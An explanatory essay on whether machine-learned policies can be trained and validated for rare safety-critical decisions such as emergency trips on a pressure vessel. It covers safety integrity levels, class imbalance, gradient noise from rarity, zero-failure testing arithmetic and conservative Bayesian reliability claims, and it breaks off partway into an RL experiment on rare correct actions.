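# Training AI for safety-critical decisions when failure examples are few, and the alternatives

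## Rare emergency decisions and how a machine is trained to make them

A protective system monitors a plant, vehicle or machine and intervenes when an accident threatens. Examples include emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, reactor protection systems in nuclear power stations and collision avoidance systems in aircraft. Engineers have traditionally built them from sensors and hand-written logic. Machine learning can instead derive the decision rule from data, but researchers disagree about whether such a rule should be trusted with these decisions. The emergencies these systems are built for almost never occur, so there are very few examples to learn from.

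Engineers call an event that requires the protective action, such as a real overpressure, a demand. They call an emergency shutdown a trip. A false trip is a shutdown when there was no demand, and a missed trip is a failure to shut down when there was one. A missed trip is far more serious because it can kill people, whereas a false trip interrupts production. Nobody can practise on real demands the way a trainee pilot can practise on hundreds of real landings, because no plant manager will burst a working pressure vessel to show a person or a program what the last ten minutes look like.

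### A pressure vessel with assumed numbers

Take a pressure vessel in a chemical plant that meets one real demand in ten years. A trip costs 500 units in lost production and restarting. A rupture costs 1,000,000. The figures are invented, but they make the structure of the decision easy to see. Assume that a trip always averts the rupture, and let p be the chance that the vessel ruptures if it keeps running. Tripping costs 500 whatever happens. Running on costs p × 1,000,000 on average. Tripping is the cheaper choice whenever

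p > 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005,

which is one chance in 2,000. (If a trip averted only eight ruptures in ten, the break-even chance would rise to 0.000625.)

At the break-even point, 1,999 of every 2,000 trips shut down a vessel that would have held, but each trip was still a reasonable decision. The decision-maker also has to distinguish a 0.0001 chance of failure from a 0.001 chance, because the vessel should keep running in the first case and be tripped in the second, even though it will almost certainly survive in both.

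Real plants consider limits on acceptable risk as well as average cost. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that authorities, companies or society set these limits. The break-even figure shows which choice to favour at a given moment, but not how much risk of rupture the neighbours should have to live with.

### How a conventional trip works

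*Control systems*, guidance on major industrial hazards from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, divides a trip system into sensors, logic and actuators. A sensor measures pressure, level or temperature. The logic compares the reading with a set point, a fixed value that leaves a margin below the safe operating limit. When the reading crosses the set point, the logic triggers an actuator, typically a valve or an electrical contactor, which brings the plant to a safe state. The plant normally stays there until somebody resets it. Designers keep the trip independent of the ordinary control system so that one fault cannot both cause the emergency and disable the response. They also prefer parts that fail safe, such as a valve that a spring closes if the air supply holding it open is lost.

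Designers choose the set point from engineering knowledge. They know from the strength of the steel and the welds what pressure the vessel can bear, and they set the trip below it. They do not need a record of ruptures at this plant, which would be useful training data for a learning method.

A sensor can miss a real emergency or signal a false one, so designers install several and combine their signals by voting. Under two-out-of-three voting, the plant shuts down when at least two of three channels signal an emergency. Suppose each channel misses an emergency with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The system then misses it only if two or more channels fail, which has probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same rule prevents one faulty sensor from shutting down a healthy plant. Reactors use variants of this rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy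 Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common arrangement of four water-level switches in two channels, called "one out of two taken twice", in which the reactor shuts down when at least one switch in each channel responds. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two planned reactors in Texas, specifies four redundant divisions of sensors, logic and actuators. It also requires proven technology, so that past failure rates can support the reliability goals.

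The voting calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. HSE warns that redundant control processors of the same design are extremely vulnerable to common mode failure, in which one cause disables several channels at once. Three copies of one trained network reading the same sensors would be the extreme case, because they would all make the same mistakes.

A trip system sits idle for years, so its faults can stay hidden, and staff have to look for them with proof tests. HSE's rule of thumb is a test interval about a tenth of the time between demands (or between failures of the system, if that is shorter), which for the vessel means testing about once a year. A test should reproduce the conditions of a real trip. Where that would be too dangerous, HSE expects the plant to explain how it will find faults that appear only under those conditions. A test of a pressure threshold differs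 little from a real trip, because a technician can apply a test pressure to the sensor and watch whether the valve closes. But if a learned rule depends on the joint pattern of forty readings, injecting one pattern shows only how the rule responds to that pattern.

The main reason to replace a threshold with a learned system is that a threshold is only as good as the variable it monitors. HSE gives the example of a stirred reactor in which the stirrer loses its blades, cooling worsens and the reaction may run away. A monitor on the shaft's speed would miss the loss because the shaft still turns, so somebody has to think in advance of monitoring its torque. A learned system might combine many readings and detect trouble that no single one reveals. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, says engineers want learning in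 such systems for richer perception and a wider range of workable environments. Learning is most attractive where nobody can write the threshold down, as with a pedestrian in a camera image, and least attractive for the plain vessel.

### Probability of failure on demand

The standard measure of a protective system is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, divides this measure into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below, which Lundteigen reproduces from the standard, apply to functions that face fewer than one demand a year on average. The last two columns show what each range would mean for the vessel if every missed trip ended in a rupture.

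| Level | PFD | Average time between ruptures | Average rupture cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 years | 1,000 to 10,000 units |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 100 to 1,000 units |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years | 10 to 100 units |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years | 1 to 10 units |

With no protection the vessel would rupture once in ten years, at an average cost of 100,000 units a year.

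People score poorly on this scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and allows one in a hundred at best, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. A trained system that supports or stands in for an operator therefore has to meet a much lower standard than one that replaces a SIL 3 trip. It is hard to assess an argument about "AI in safety systems" without knowing which of these two roles the AI would have.

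PFD also leaves out false trips. A system that shut the plant down at every small rise in pressure would hardly ever miss a demand. If it caused one false trip a day, those trips would cost 182,500 units a year, nearly twice the average cost of having no protection. Any fair test of a trained policy has to count both missed demands and false trips.

A good PFD alone does not earn a system a safety integrity level. Lundteigen explains that PFD does not capture every type of failure, so the standard attaches stricter rules on hardware, software, procedures and tools to each higher level. On her reading, the current edition, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence, partly because training data specify the system's function only implicitly and nobody can review a trained function line by line as they would conventional code. Engineers raised similar complaints about programmable controllers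 in the 1980s, when they objected that software was less transparent than wired relays and that its faults could lie hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave those controllers an agreed route into safety systems. That precedent is a reason not to assume that the exclusion of artificial intelligence is permanent, though a programmable controller still executes a rule that somebody wrote and somebody else can check. Voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry of IEC (2026), which lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes of scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

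### Three ways to train the decision

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, "trip above the set point" is a one-line policy. Training produces a policy from data, and the main training methods differ in the data they require.

Supervised learning fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer. For the vessel, an example would be a set of readings labelled "trip" or "run on". One set of readings per second over ten years gives about 315 million examples, and every example labelled "trip" comes from the same episode. A model that never trips gets all the others right, so its accuracy over the decade rounds to 100 per cent, but its PFD is 1. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones. Engineers can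 counter this by weighting each error by its cost, a technique called cost-sensitive learning. For the vessel, a missed trip would then count about 2,000 times as much as a false one. The weighting makes the single recorded demand matter more to the fit, but the model still has only that one demand to learn from.

The labels are also unreliable. Once operators trip a plant, nobody finds out whether the vessel would have ruptured, so even a long record of successful trips doesn't show which were necessary.

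Imitation learning uses recordings of experts at work and takes its labels from what they did, so engineers don't have to decide afterwards what the right answer was. But if an operator meets only one demand in ten years, the recordings will consist almost entirely of the operator leaving the plant alone. They will also include the operator's errors, which a faithful copy reproduces. HSE's figures put the rate of wrong responses at between one in a hundred and one in ten demands. Engineers can instead ask experts to judge invented or simulated emergencies. This yields as many examples as the experts are willing to judge, but the labels are based on what people believe they would do.

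Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use labels. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its policy so that actions with better results become more likely. It needs trials, including some that go wrong. On the real vessel, with a penalty of 500 for each trip and 1,000,000 for a rupture, the program would be penalised immediately for tripping, but tripping would bring a benefit perhaps once a decade. Until the first rupture, years of experience would push it towards never tripping. Collecting 100 demands would take 1,000 years of operation, or ten years at a hundred identical vessels. Designers can speed up learning by penalising high pressure itself, which happens far more often than rupture, but they are then using engineering knowledge to supply the connection between pressure and rupture that the program was supposed to discover.

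In practice, then, RL for emergencies relies on a simulator. The National Academies say simulated data are often necessary when real data on rare but dangerous scenarios are hard to collect. They also list the resulting mismatch between how the simulator and the real system behave, known as the simulation gap, among the causes of failure after deployment.

All three methods share another weakness. The National Academies caution that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs that its training data does not cover. An emergency produces unusual readings almost by definition, so the policy has seen the fewest examples of the situations it most needs to handle well.

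### Three separate questions

An experimenter with a simulator can test directly whether a machine learns the right response, because the experimenter decides when a demand occurs and can count the misses. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because the components' statistical assumptions discount rare events. They treat this as a reason for redesign rather than an impossibility. They propose dividing the operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, into scenarios and engineering the training data so that each scenario reaches its own accuracy target. That would keep the common cases from outweighing the rare ones, if someone can obtain realistic data for the rare ones.

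Showing that the response is reliable is a separate problem. A network might be about to answer every demand correctly for the next century, but its owner would have no evidence of this on the day of installation. The National Academies compare safety standards with ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. An error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, while safety standards envisage failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and the committee considers that gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 10⁻⁹ in IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, not errors per photograph, and applies to functions that work continuously or face frequent demands. For a trip that faces rare demands, a miss rate of 5 per cent would fall inside the numerical range of SIL 1. However, an average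 error rate over ordinary inputs, such as the photographs, gives almost no information about the miss rate on demands. Establishing that rate takes either a great many demands or an argument that does not depend on counting them.

A policy that learns well and passes its tests may still be the wrong choice if another method does better. For the plain vessel, a pressure switch is hard to improve on. For harder cases, there are three main alternatives. Engineers can write a specification, which a shield can enforce by blocking or replacing any action that might violate it. They can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Or they can use model-based planning, which computes the expected consequences of each action from an explicit model of the world. These methods rely on knowledge of how the plant works instead of examples of failure,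 and they go wrong when that knowledge is wrong, for instance when nobody foresaw that the stirrer could lose its blades. A fair comparison with a trained policy gives both the same demands and the same allowance of false trips.

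## What statistics says about learning and testing with few failures

Ten years of readings from the pressure vessel cover about 315 million seconds. If signs of trouble appear one minute before a rupture, only 60 of those seconds show signs of the single real demand, or about one in five million. Statisticians call this class imbalance. The imbalance makes it hard to fit a rule that recognises those 60 seconds, and even harder to show that the rule would recognise the next demand.

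### False trips and the cost of finding out

A year has 31.5 million seconds, so a detector that catches every emergency but raises a false alarm in one ordinary second out of a million would falsely trip the vessel about 32 times a year. Over the decade, it would cause roughly 315 false trips and one necessary trip.

Under the assumed costs, this detector is better than no protection. Its false alarms cost about 16,000 units a year, while an unprotected vessel loses an average of 100,000 a year. The detector would break even at about six false alarms per million seconds. But a plant that already has a working pressure switch would gain little from a second device that shuts it down every twelve days, and operators would soon have reason to doubt its alarms.

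Designers might require two consecutive alarms before a trip. If errors in successive seconds were independent, that would cut false trips to about one in 30,000 years. Such errors are rarely independent, though, because a drifting sensor spoils thousands of readings in a row.

Data alone are also a poor guide to which states are dangerous. An engineer may want to know whether the vessel can safely run through a state such as pressure slightly above normal with the temperature rising. The break-even chance of rupture is 0.0005. If the true chance were that high, the probability of 5,990 visits without a rupture would be 0.9995^5,990, or about 0.05. So the engineer needs about 6,000 visits without a rupture to rule out a chance of 0.0005 or more with 95 per cent confidence.

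If the state arises once a month, 6,000 visits take 500 years, and the operators must leave the vessel running every time. The experiment would also destroy many vessels that were safe enough to pass. Even if the chance of rupture per visit is 0.0001, a fifth of the break-even level, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one rupture in 6,000 visits.

No one can learn about a plant's states one at a time like this. A learning method has to assume that what happened in one state is informative about similar states, and the result depends on which states it treats as similar.

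### Why a low average error can hide missed emergencies

Most supervised learning picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong each answer is. The principle is called empirical risk minimisation. For m examples with inputs x and correct answers y, training looks for the rule h that minimises

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)],

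where L is the loss.

If every error counts the same, a rule that never trips beats the detector described above, because it is wrong for 60 seconds in ten years and the detector is wrong for 315. If the loss is the actual cost, the detector is better. Its false trips cost about 157,500 units, while the one rupture that results from never tripping costs 1,000,000. Part of the objection to averaging therefore disappears once engineers choose a sensible loss. The vessel's break-even rule itself minimises an average cost.

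Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, raise objections to empirical risk minimisation that a better loss function does not resolve. They define safety as reducing both risk (expected harm) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove). Empirical risk minimisation addresses only risk, and it assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will later handle. For a vessel, a new feedstock or a replaced valve might break that assumption.

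Even if the distribution stays the same, there may be no examples from large regions where the probability is low. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the learned rule in those regions depends entirely on inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Two networks could give the same output for every second of the ten-year record but different outputs for a pressure that was never recorded. This seems to me the most serious of their objections for emergencies, because the missing regions are the ones that matter in an emergency.

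They also observe that a real system makes a finite number of decisions, so the losses it causes may be much larger than the average that training minimised. An unprotected vessel with an average cost of 100,000 units a year typically has nine years without loss and one that costs a million. A company with a thousand such vessels would come close to the average cost per vessel each year, unlike a company with only one.

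One remedy is the reject option, in which the model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Designers usually trigger it for inputs close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this fails where training data are sparse, because inductive bias determines where the boundary lies there. A network can place an unfamiliar input far from the boundary and so appear confident about it. They recommend sending every rare combination of inputs for manual examination, if there is time. For the vessel, the automatic equivalent is to trip on any unfamiliar reading. That is safe, but one such reading a week would cause 52 trips a year, more than the detector did.

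### What reweighting and oversampling can repair

Cost-sensitive weighting, or reweighting, corrects the preference for never tripping. So does oversampling, which uses the rare examples more often in training. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, and a batch of 1,000 seconds from the vessel has about one chance in 5,000 of containing any of the 60 that matter. With reweighting alone, training would go through thousands of batches without an emergency and then make one very large update to the network, while oversampling spreads the effect of the rare examples over many smaller updates.

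Oversampling distorts the model's probabilities, but simple arithmetic can correct them. Suppose half the training examples come from the emergency. The model's output then assumes that an emergency is as likely as normal operation before any readings are taken. On that assumption, an output of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying these by the true starting odds, about 1 to 5 million, gives a real probability of about 0.00002, far below the break-even chance of 0.0005. The model should trip the vessel only when its output passes about 99.96 per cent.

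Neither method adds information about emergencies, because the 60 seconds still come from one episode. If a pump happened to be off for maintenance that day, a stopped pump predicts the rupture as well as rising pressure does, and repeating the episode a million times would not help tell the two explanations apart.

Results from driving fit this account. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes training that concentrates on the worst cases by minimising the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only the losses above a chosen percentile. At each step, the researchers ran a batch through the network, found the loss at that percentile and updated the network using only the samples above it. They reported significantly better performance on rare events and somewhat worse performance on common ones. Such a method can make better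 use of hard examples, but the data must contain some.

Liu and Feng (2024) say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rebalancing methods usually handle imbalances below about 1,000 to one, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to one. The vessel's imbalance is five million to one. However, the ratio alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because ten thousand identical vessels would have the same ratio as one vessel but would supply 10,000 demands to learn from.

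### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng also argue that rarity disrupts training itself. A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each batch of data, the program calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the objective, and moves the numbers accordingly. The result is a noisy estimate of the true gradient because it uses a batch and not all possible data.

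Their theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient. Let Y be the contribution of one random sample to one component of the gradient, so that the true value of that component is the average, E[Y]. The ordinary estimate averages Y over n samples, and its variance, the usual measure of noise, is Var(Y)/n. Suppose only a share ρ of the samples is informative, and let B equal 1 for an informative sample and 0 for any other. The alternative estimate averages Y × B, which replaces every uninformative contribution with zero.

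The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the uninformative contributions cancel out on average, so both estimates aim at the same true gradient. The second is that the size of a contribution is independent of whether the sample is informative. In symbols,

E[Y² × B] = ρ × E[Y²].

The variance of a single term in the alternative estimate is then

E[Y² × B] − E[Y]² = ρ × E[Y²] − E[Y]².

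Since ρ is at most 1, this is no larger than ρ × (E[Y²] − E[Y]²), which equals ρ × Var(Y). Turning the inequality round, the ordinary estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the alternative. If one sample in a million is informative, ordinary training is at least a million times noisier. (Liu and Feng write the same factor as 10^r, where r is the number of powers of ten in the rarity.)

The alternative estimate still divides by all n samples. It helps by removing noise, but it does not reduce the number of emergencies somebody has to collect. It also requires a way to tell which samples are informative. In the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng caution that the informative set must include near misses as well as crashes, because training needs to compare failures with successful escapes.

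The independence assumption carries most of the weight. Without it, and ignoring a negligible term, the ratio of the two variances is

1 + (1 − ρ) × a / (ρ × b),

where a is the average squared contribution of an uninformative sample and b is that of an informative one. With ρ at one in a million, equal values of a and b give the full factor of a million. If a is a thousandth of b, the factor drops to about 1,000. If a is a millionth of b, it drops to 2, and if uninformative samples contribute exactly nothing, the two estimates are equally noisy.

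Liu and Feng defend the assumption as approximately true at the start of training, when a network's random initial settings largely determine the gradient. They say they make both assumptions mainly to simplify the analysis. The defence is plausible, but there are problems when the detector is a simple supervised one. Standard training corrects such a detector in proportion to the gap between its output and the label, which is 1 for an emergency and 0 otherwise. At the start, the output might be 0.5 for every second. The gaps are then equally large, as the independence assumption requires, but the ordinary seconds all push the output down, so they do not cancel. The independence assumption fails later, when the detector outputs nearly 0 on ordinary seconds and their contributions become tiny, while a missed emergency still produces a gap of nearly 1.

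It is also strange to expect the contributions from ordinary seconds to cancel in a trip system, because those seconds discourage false trips. A detector trained on the 60 emergency seconds alone would always trip. The assumptions better suit some forms of reinforcement learning, where a sample's contribution can be its reward multiplied by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. When the choice of action made no difference to the reward, these contributions cancel on average but still add noise individually. Liu and Feng's own example is close to this. They train background vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres that test a self-driving car, and most uneventful driving gives no information about how to do that.

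The theorem therefore describes a real source of noise but does not prove that a network cannot learn from rare events. Using larger batches or removing uninformative samples reduces the noise. Liu and Feng suggest collecting more rare events, reducing how often they occur, and building models that generalise and reason better. They support the last suggestion by pointing out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. A new driver has seen almost no crashes but already knows that cars are solid and that children run after balls. The 315 million seconds from the vessel do not contain this knowledge.

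### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Testing a finished system involves no gradients, but it depends just as heavily on the number of demands. Suppose the system's PFD is p, and it faces n independent demands that are representative of real ones. The chance that it answers all of them is (1 − p)^n. To reject a PFD of p or worse with 95 per cent confidence, a clean run must be unlikely if the PFD really is p, with a probability of at most α = 0.05:

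(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For small p and 95 per cent confidence, this is close to 3/p. The table shows the formula's result at the upper PFD limit of each of the four safety integrity levels, and how long that many demands would take to arise naturally on the vessel.

| PFD to rule out | Demands without a miss, 95% confidence | Demands without a miss, 99% confidence | Years at one demand in ten years, 95% confidence |
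|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 | 44 | 290 |
| 0.01 (SIL 2) | 299 | 459 | 2,990 |
| 0.001 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 | 29,950 |
| 0.0001 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 46,050 | 299,560 |

These are the best cases because they assume no misses. If engineers plan in advance to tolerate one miss, they need about 4,700 demands instead of 2,995. If they repair the system after a miss, they have a new system, and the old successes no longer count in full.

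False trips are much easier to test for, because data from ordinary operation are plentiful. Three years of recorded data without a false trip are enough to rule out a rate of one a year or more with 95 per cent confidence. A company could do this test in an afternoon by running a new detector on old recordings.

Systems that run continuously have failure rates per hour instead. If failures arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), so the required test is about 3/r hours. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, that is 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

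### The limit applies to all complex software

Engineers knew about these numbers long before anyone proposed neural networks for emergency decisions. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and considered conventional programs for aircraft and similar systems. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed once. Ten thousand copies would take 114 years. (The requirement is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ an hour, so a failure-free test at 95 per cent confidence would take 3.42 million years. The average wait for a single failure is about a third of that.)

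Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could shorten the wait by repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement, a technique called reliability growth modelling. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs one by one from six programs. In one program the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed took between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even a perfect model of the trend would not have helped, because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

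Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They represent the belief about the failure rate by a standard bell-like or skewed curve, the gamma distribution, with two adjustable numbers a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

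((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance (a = 1, b = 0), this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To expect a median of a billion hours before failure, the observer must see a billion hours of failure-free operation. A stronger starting belief shortens the test only if it already provides most of the confidence required. In their example, someone who wants a median of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand must believe from the start that the median is a million hours.

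Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence helped less than they had hoped. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior view should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails. They also considered having separate teams build versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

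Their argument covers any complex design, including complex hardware, because it rests on design faults and the shortage of evidence about them. An objection to a neural network only because nobody can test it to 10⁻⁹ applies equally to a million lines of hand-written code. Trained systems have the further disadvantage that line-by-line review cannot supplement the tests. A simple pressure switch avoids much of the difficulty because it responds to one variable in a predictable way, so a few tests around the set point reveal nearly everything about its logic.

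### Miles as a measure of testing

Self-driving cars brought the same calculation to public attention. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, treating each mile as a demand. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than human drivers', a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

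A fleet will not be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a test needs when some deaths occur. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If a fleet is truly 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it must drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this, and 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance.

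More frequent events are easier to measure. Ruling out the human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the hundred cars could drive in two months. A larger fleet also helps, since ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But those cars would already be sharing the road with the public, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy them.

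Waiting for proof also does harm if the existing system is dangerous. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Kalra (2017) said that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles would needlessly prolong the risks of human drivers. This reasoning applies less well to the pressure vessel, where the alternative to a trained policy is usually a cheap switch with a good record.

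### Testing on simulated demands

Most miles contain no emergency, so a test that counts miles spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Engineers can test a shutdown system more efficiently because it matters only when a demand occurs. If they can generate demands artificially, they can run 2,995 simulations instead of waiting the 29,950 years in the table. At ten minutes each, run one after another, the simulations would take about three weeks.

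Butler and Finelli recognised this possibility. They calculated how long it would take to test their one-in-a-billion requirement if a computer could try each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. A system with one input a day would need 1.32 years, and a system with one a month only 16 days. They doubted that many real systems would benefit, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check each answer. For a trip, however, checking is fairly easy because the simulator's designers know when they have caused a demand.

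So testing can support a modest claim, such as a PFD below 0.001, provided that the simulated demands closely resemble real ones. If 2 per cent of real demands are of a kind the simulator never produces, and the system misses all of them, its PFD is at least 0.02, even if it handles a million simulated demands perfectly. To support a claim of 0.001, engineers need a good reason to believe that fewer than one real demand in a thousand is both missing from the simulator and mishandled by the system. They cannot establish that by counting real demands, because that would again take 29,950 years.

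The demands must also be new to the system, so they cannot include any used in training, and engineers must not adjust the system between the test and its installation. Littlewood and Strigini warn that, for any software, reliability measured in one environment does not predict reliability in another, and that nobody knows how to convert one measurement into the other.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose engineers create 3,000 demands by making 30 small variations on each of 100 scenarios. If the variations of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the engineers really have 100 tests, and a run without failures rules out only a PFD above about 0.03. Statisticians have therefore looked for claims that hold even if the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022)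 presents a method in which an assessor states partial confidence that the results are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the PFD consistent with those beliefs.

### Counting proof and design evidence as prior belief

That calculation belongs to a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible value of the PFD, and few engineers could justify one. In the conservative version, they state a few beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples of such beliefs. An assessor might be 80 per cent confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically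 in a certain state, or 90 per cent confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001.

The mathematics is short enough to work through. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults at all, perhaps because of a formal proof. The assessor wants to claim that the PFD is at most 0.001. The most pessimistic prior consistent with θ places the remaining belief, 1 − θ, just above 0.001, where a faulty system has the best chance of passing the tests undetected. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets out, a system with PFD x answers n independent demands with probability (1 − x)^n. After n successes, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

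θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n).

An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that a system is fault-free needs 747 clean demands to reach 95 per cent. Starting at 80 per cent takes 1,558 demands, and starting at 50 per cent takes 2,943, almost the same as the 2,995 given by the simple formula. Starting at 10 per cent takes 5,140. An assessor who starts with no confidence never reaches 95 per cent, because the worst prior then places all belief just above 0.001 and no run of successes can shift it.

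A single miss would show that the system has a fault and would remove the confidence that supported the calculation.

With the second kind of belief, testing can fail to raise the assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the PFD is at most 0.001. The most pessimistic prior puts 90 per cent of the belief exactly at 0.001 and the rest just above it. Systems with either PFD pass tests almost equally often, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90 per cent no matter how many demands the system answers. To raise it, the assessor has to add another belief or accept a weaker claim. For example, about 750 successes are enough to claim a PFD of at most 0.002 with 95 per cent confidence.

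*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) concludes more generally that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim being assessed. An assessor therefore cannot choose one prior that seems pessimistic and assume it will be conservative in every case.

For trained systems, the difficulty is justifying a value for θ. A few lines of trip logic might be free of faults, and a proof could justify high confidence in that. A network that interprets forty noisy readings will almost certainly misjudge some emergencies, so the belief that it has no faults is rarely credible. Engineers might instead defend a belief that its PFD is low, or prove that it has no faults within some limited range of inputs. With such a proof, they would still need evidence of how often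 real demands fall inside that range.

Prior belief also reduces testing too little to make the most ambitious reliability claims testable. Starting at 90 per cent confidence cuts the number of tests to a quarter, which makes a SIL 3 test much shorter but reduces 342,000 years only to about 85,000. Littlewood and Strigini therefore favoured designing plants so that no single piece of software has to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which engineers could never assume a PFD below 0.0001 for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

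## Training experiments in which the right action is rare

A simulator can generate as many emergencies as its designers like, but a program may still not learn to respond to them if it almost never tries the right response. Suppose a policy has copied the vessel's operators for ten years and, like them, nearly always leaves the plant running. It might trip the plant in only one of a thousand simulated emergencies, which would give reinforcement learning (RL) a single success to learn from.

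In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare the right action can become before RL stops finding it. They used a toy puzzle because they could calculate the right answer exactly.

### The key and the hammer

In the puzzle, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. If the lock is normal, the key opens it four times in five and the hammer does nothing. If the lock has changed, only the hammer works. The player can find out which kind of lock it is only by trying the tools, and every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing".

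Suppose 5 per cent of locks have changed. After the key has failed k times, the probability that this lock is one of them is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails in a normal lock. The formula gives 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. If this probability is π and the player has one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

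A scripted Bayesian player made the moves in 9 million generated games, which covered 39 pairings of an obstacle with its usual tool. The player switched tools with a probability equal to its current belief that the lock had changed, so it chose the hammer 57 per cent of the time after two failures. Small language models trained from scratch to continue these games chose the hammer 56 per cent of the time in the same situation.

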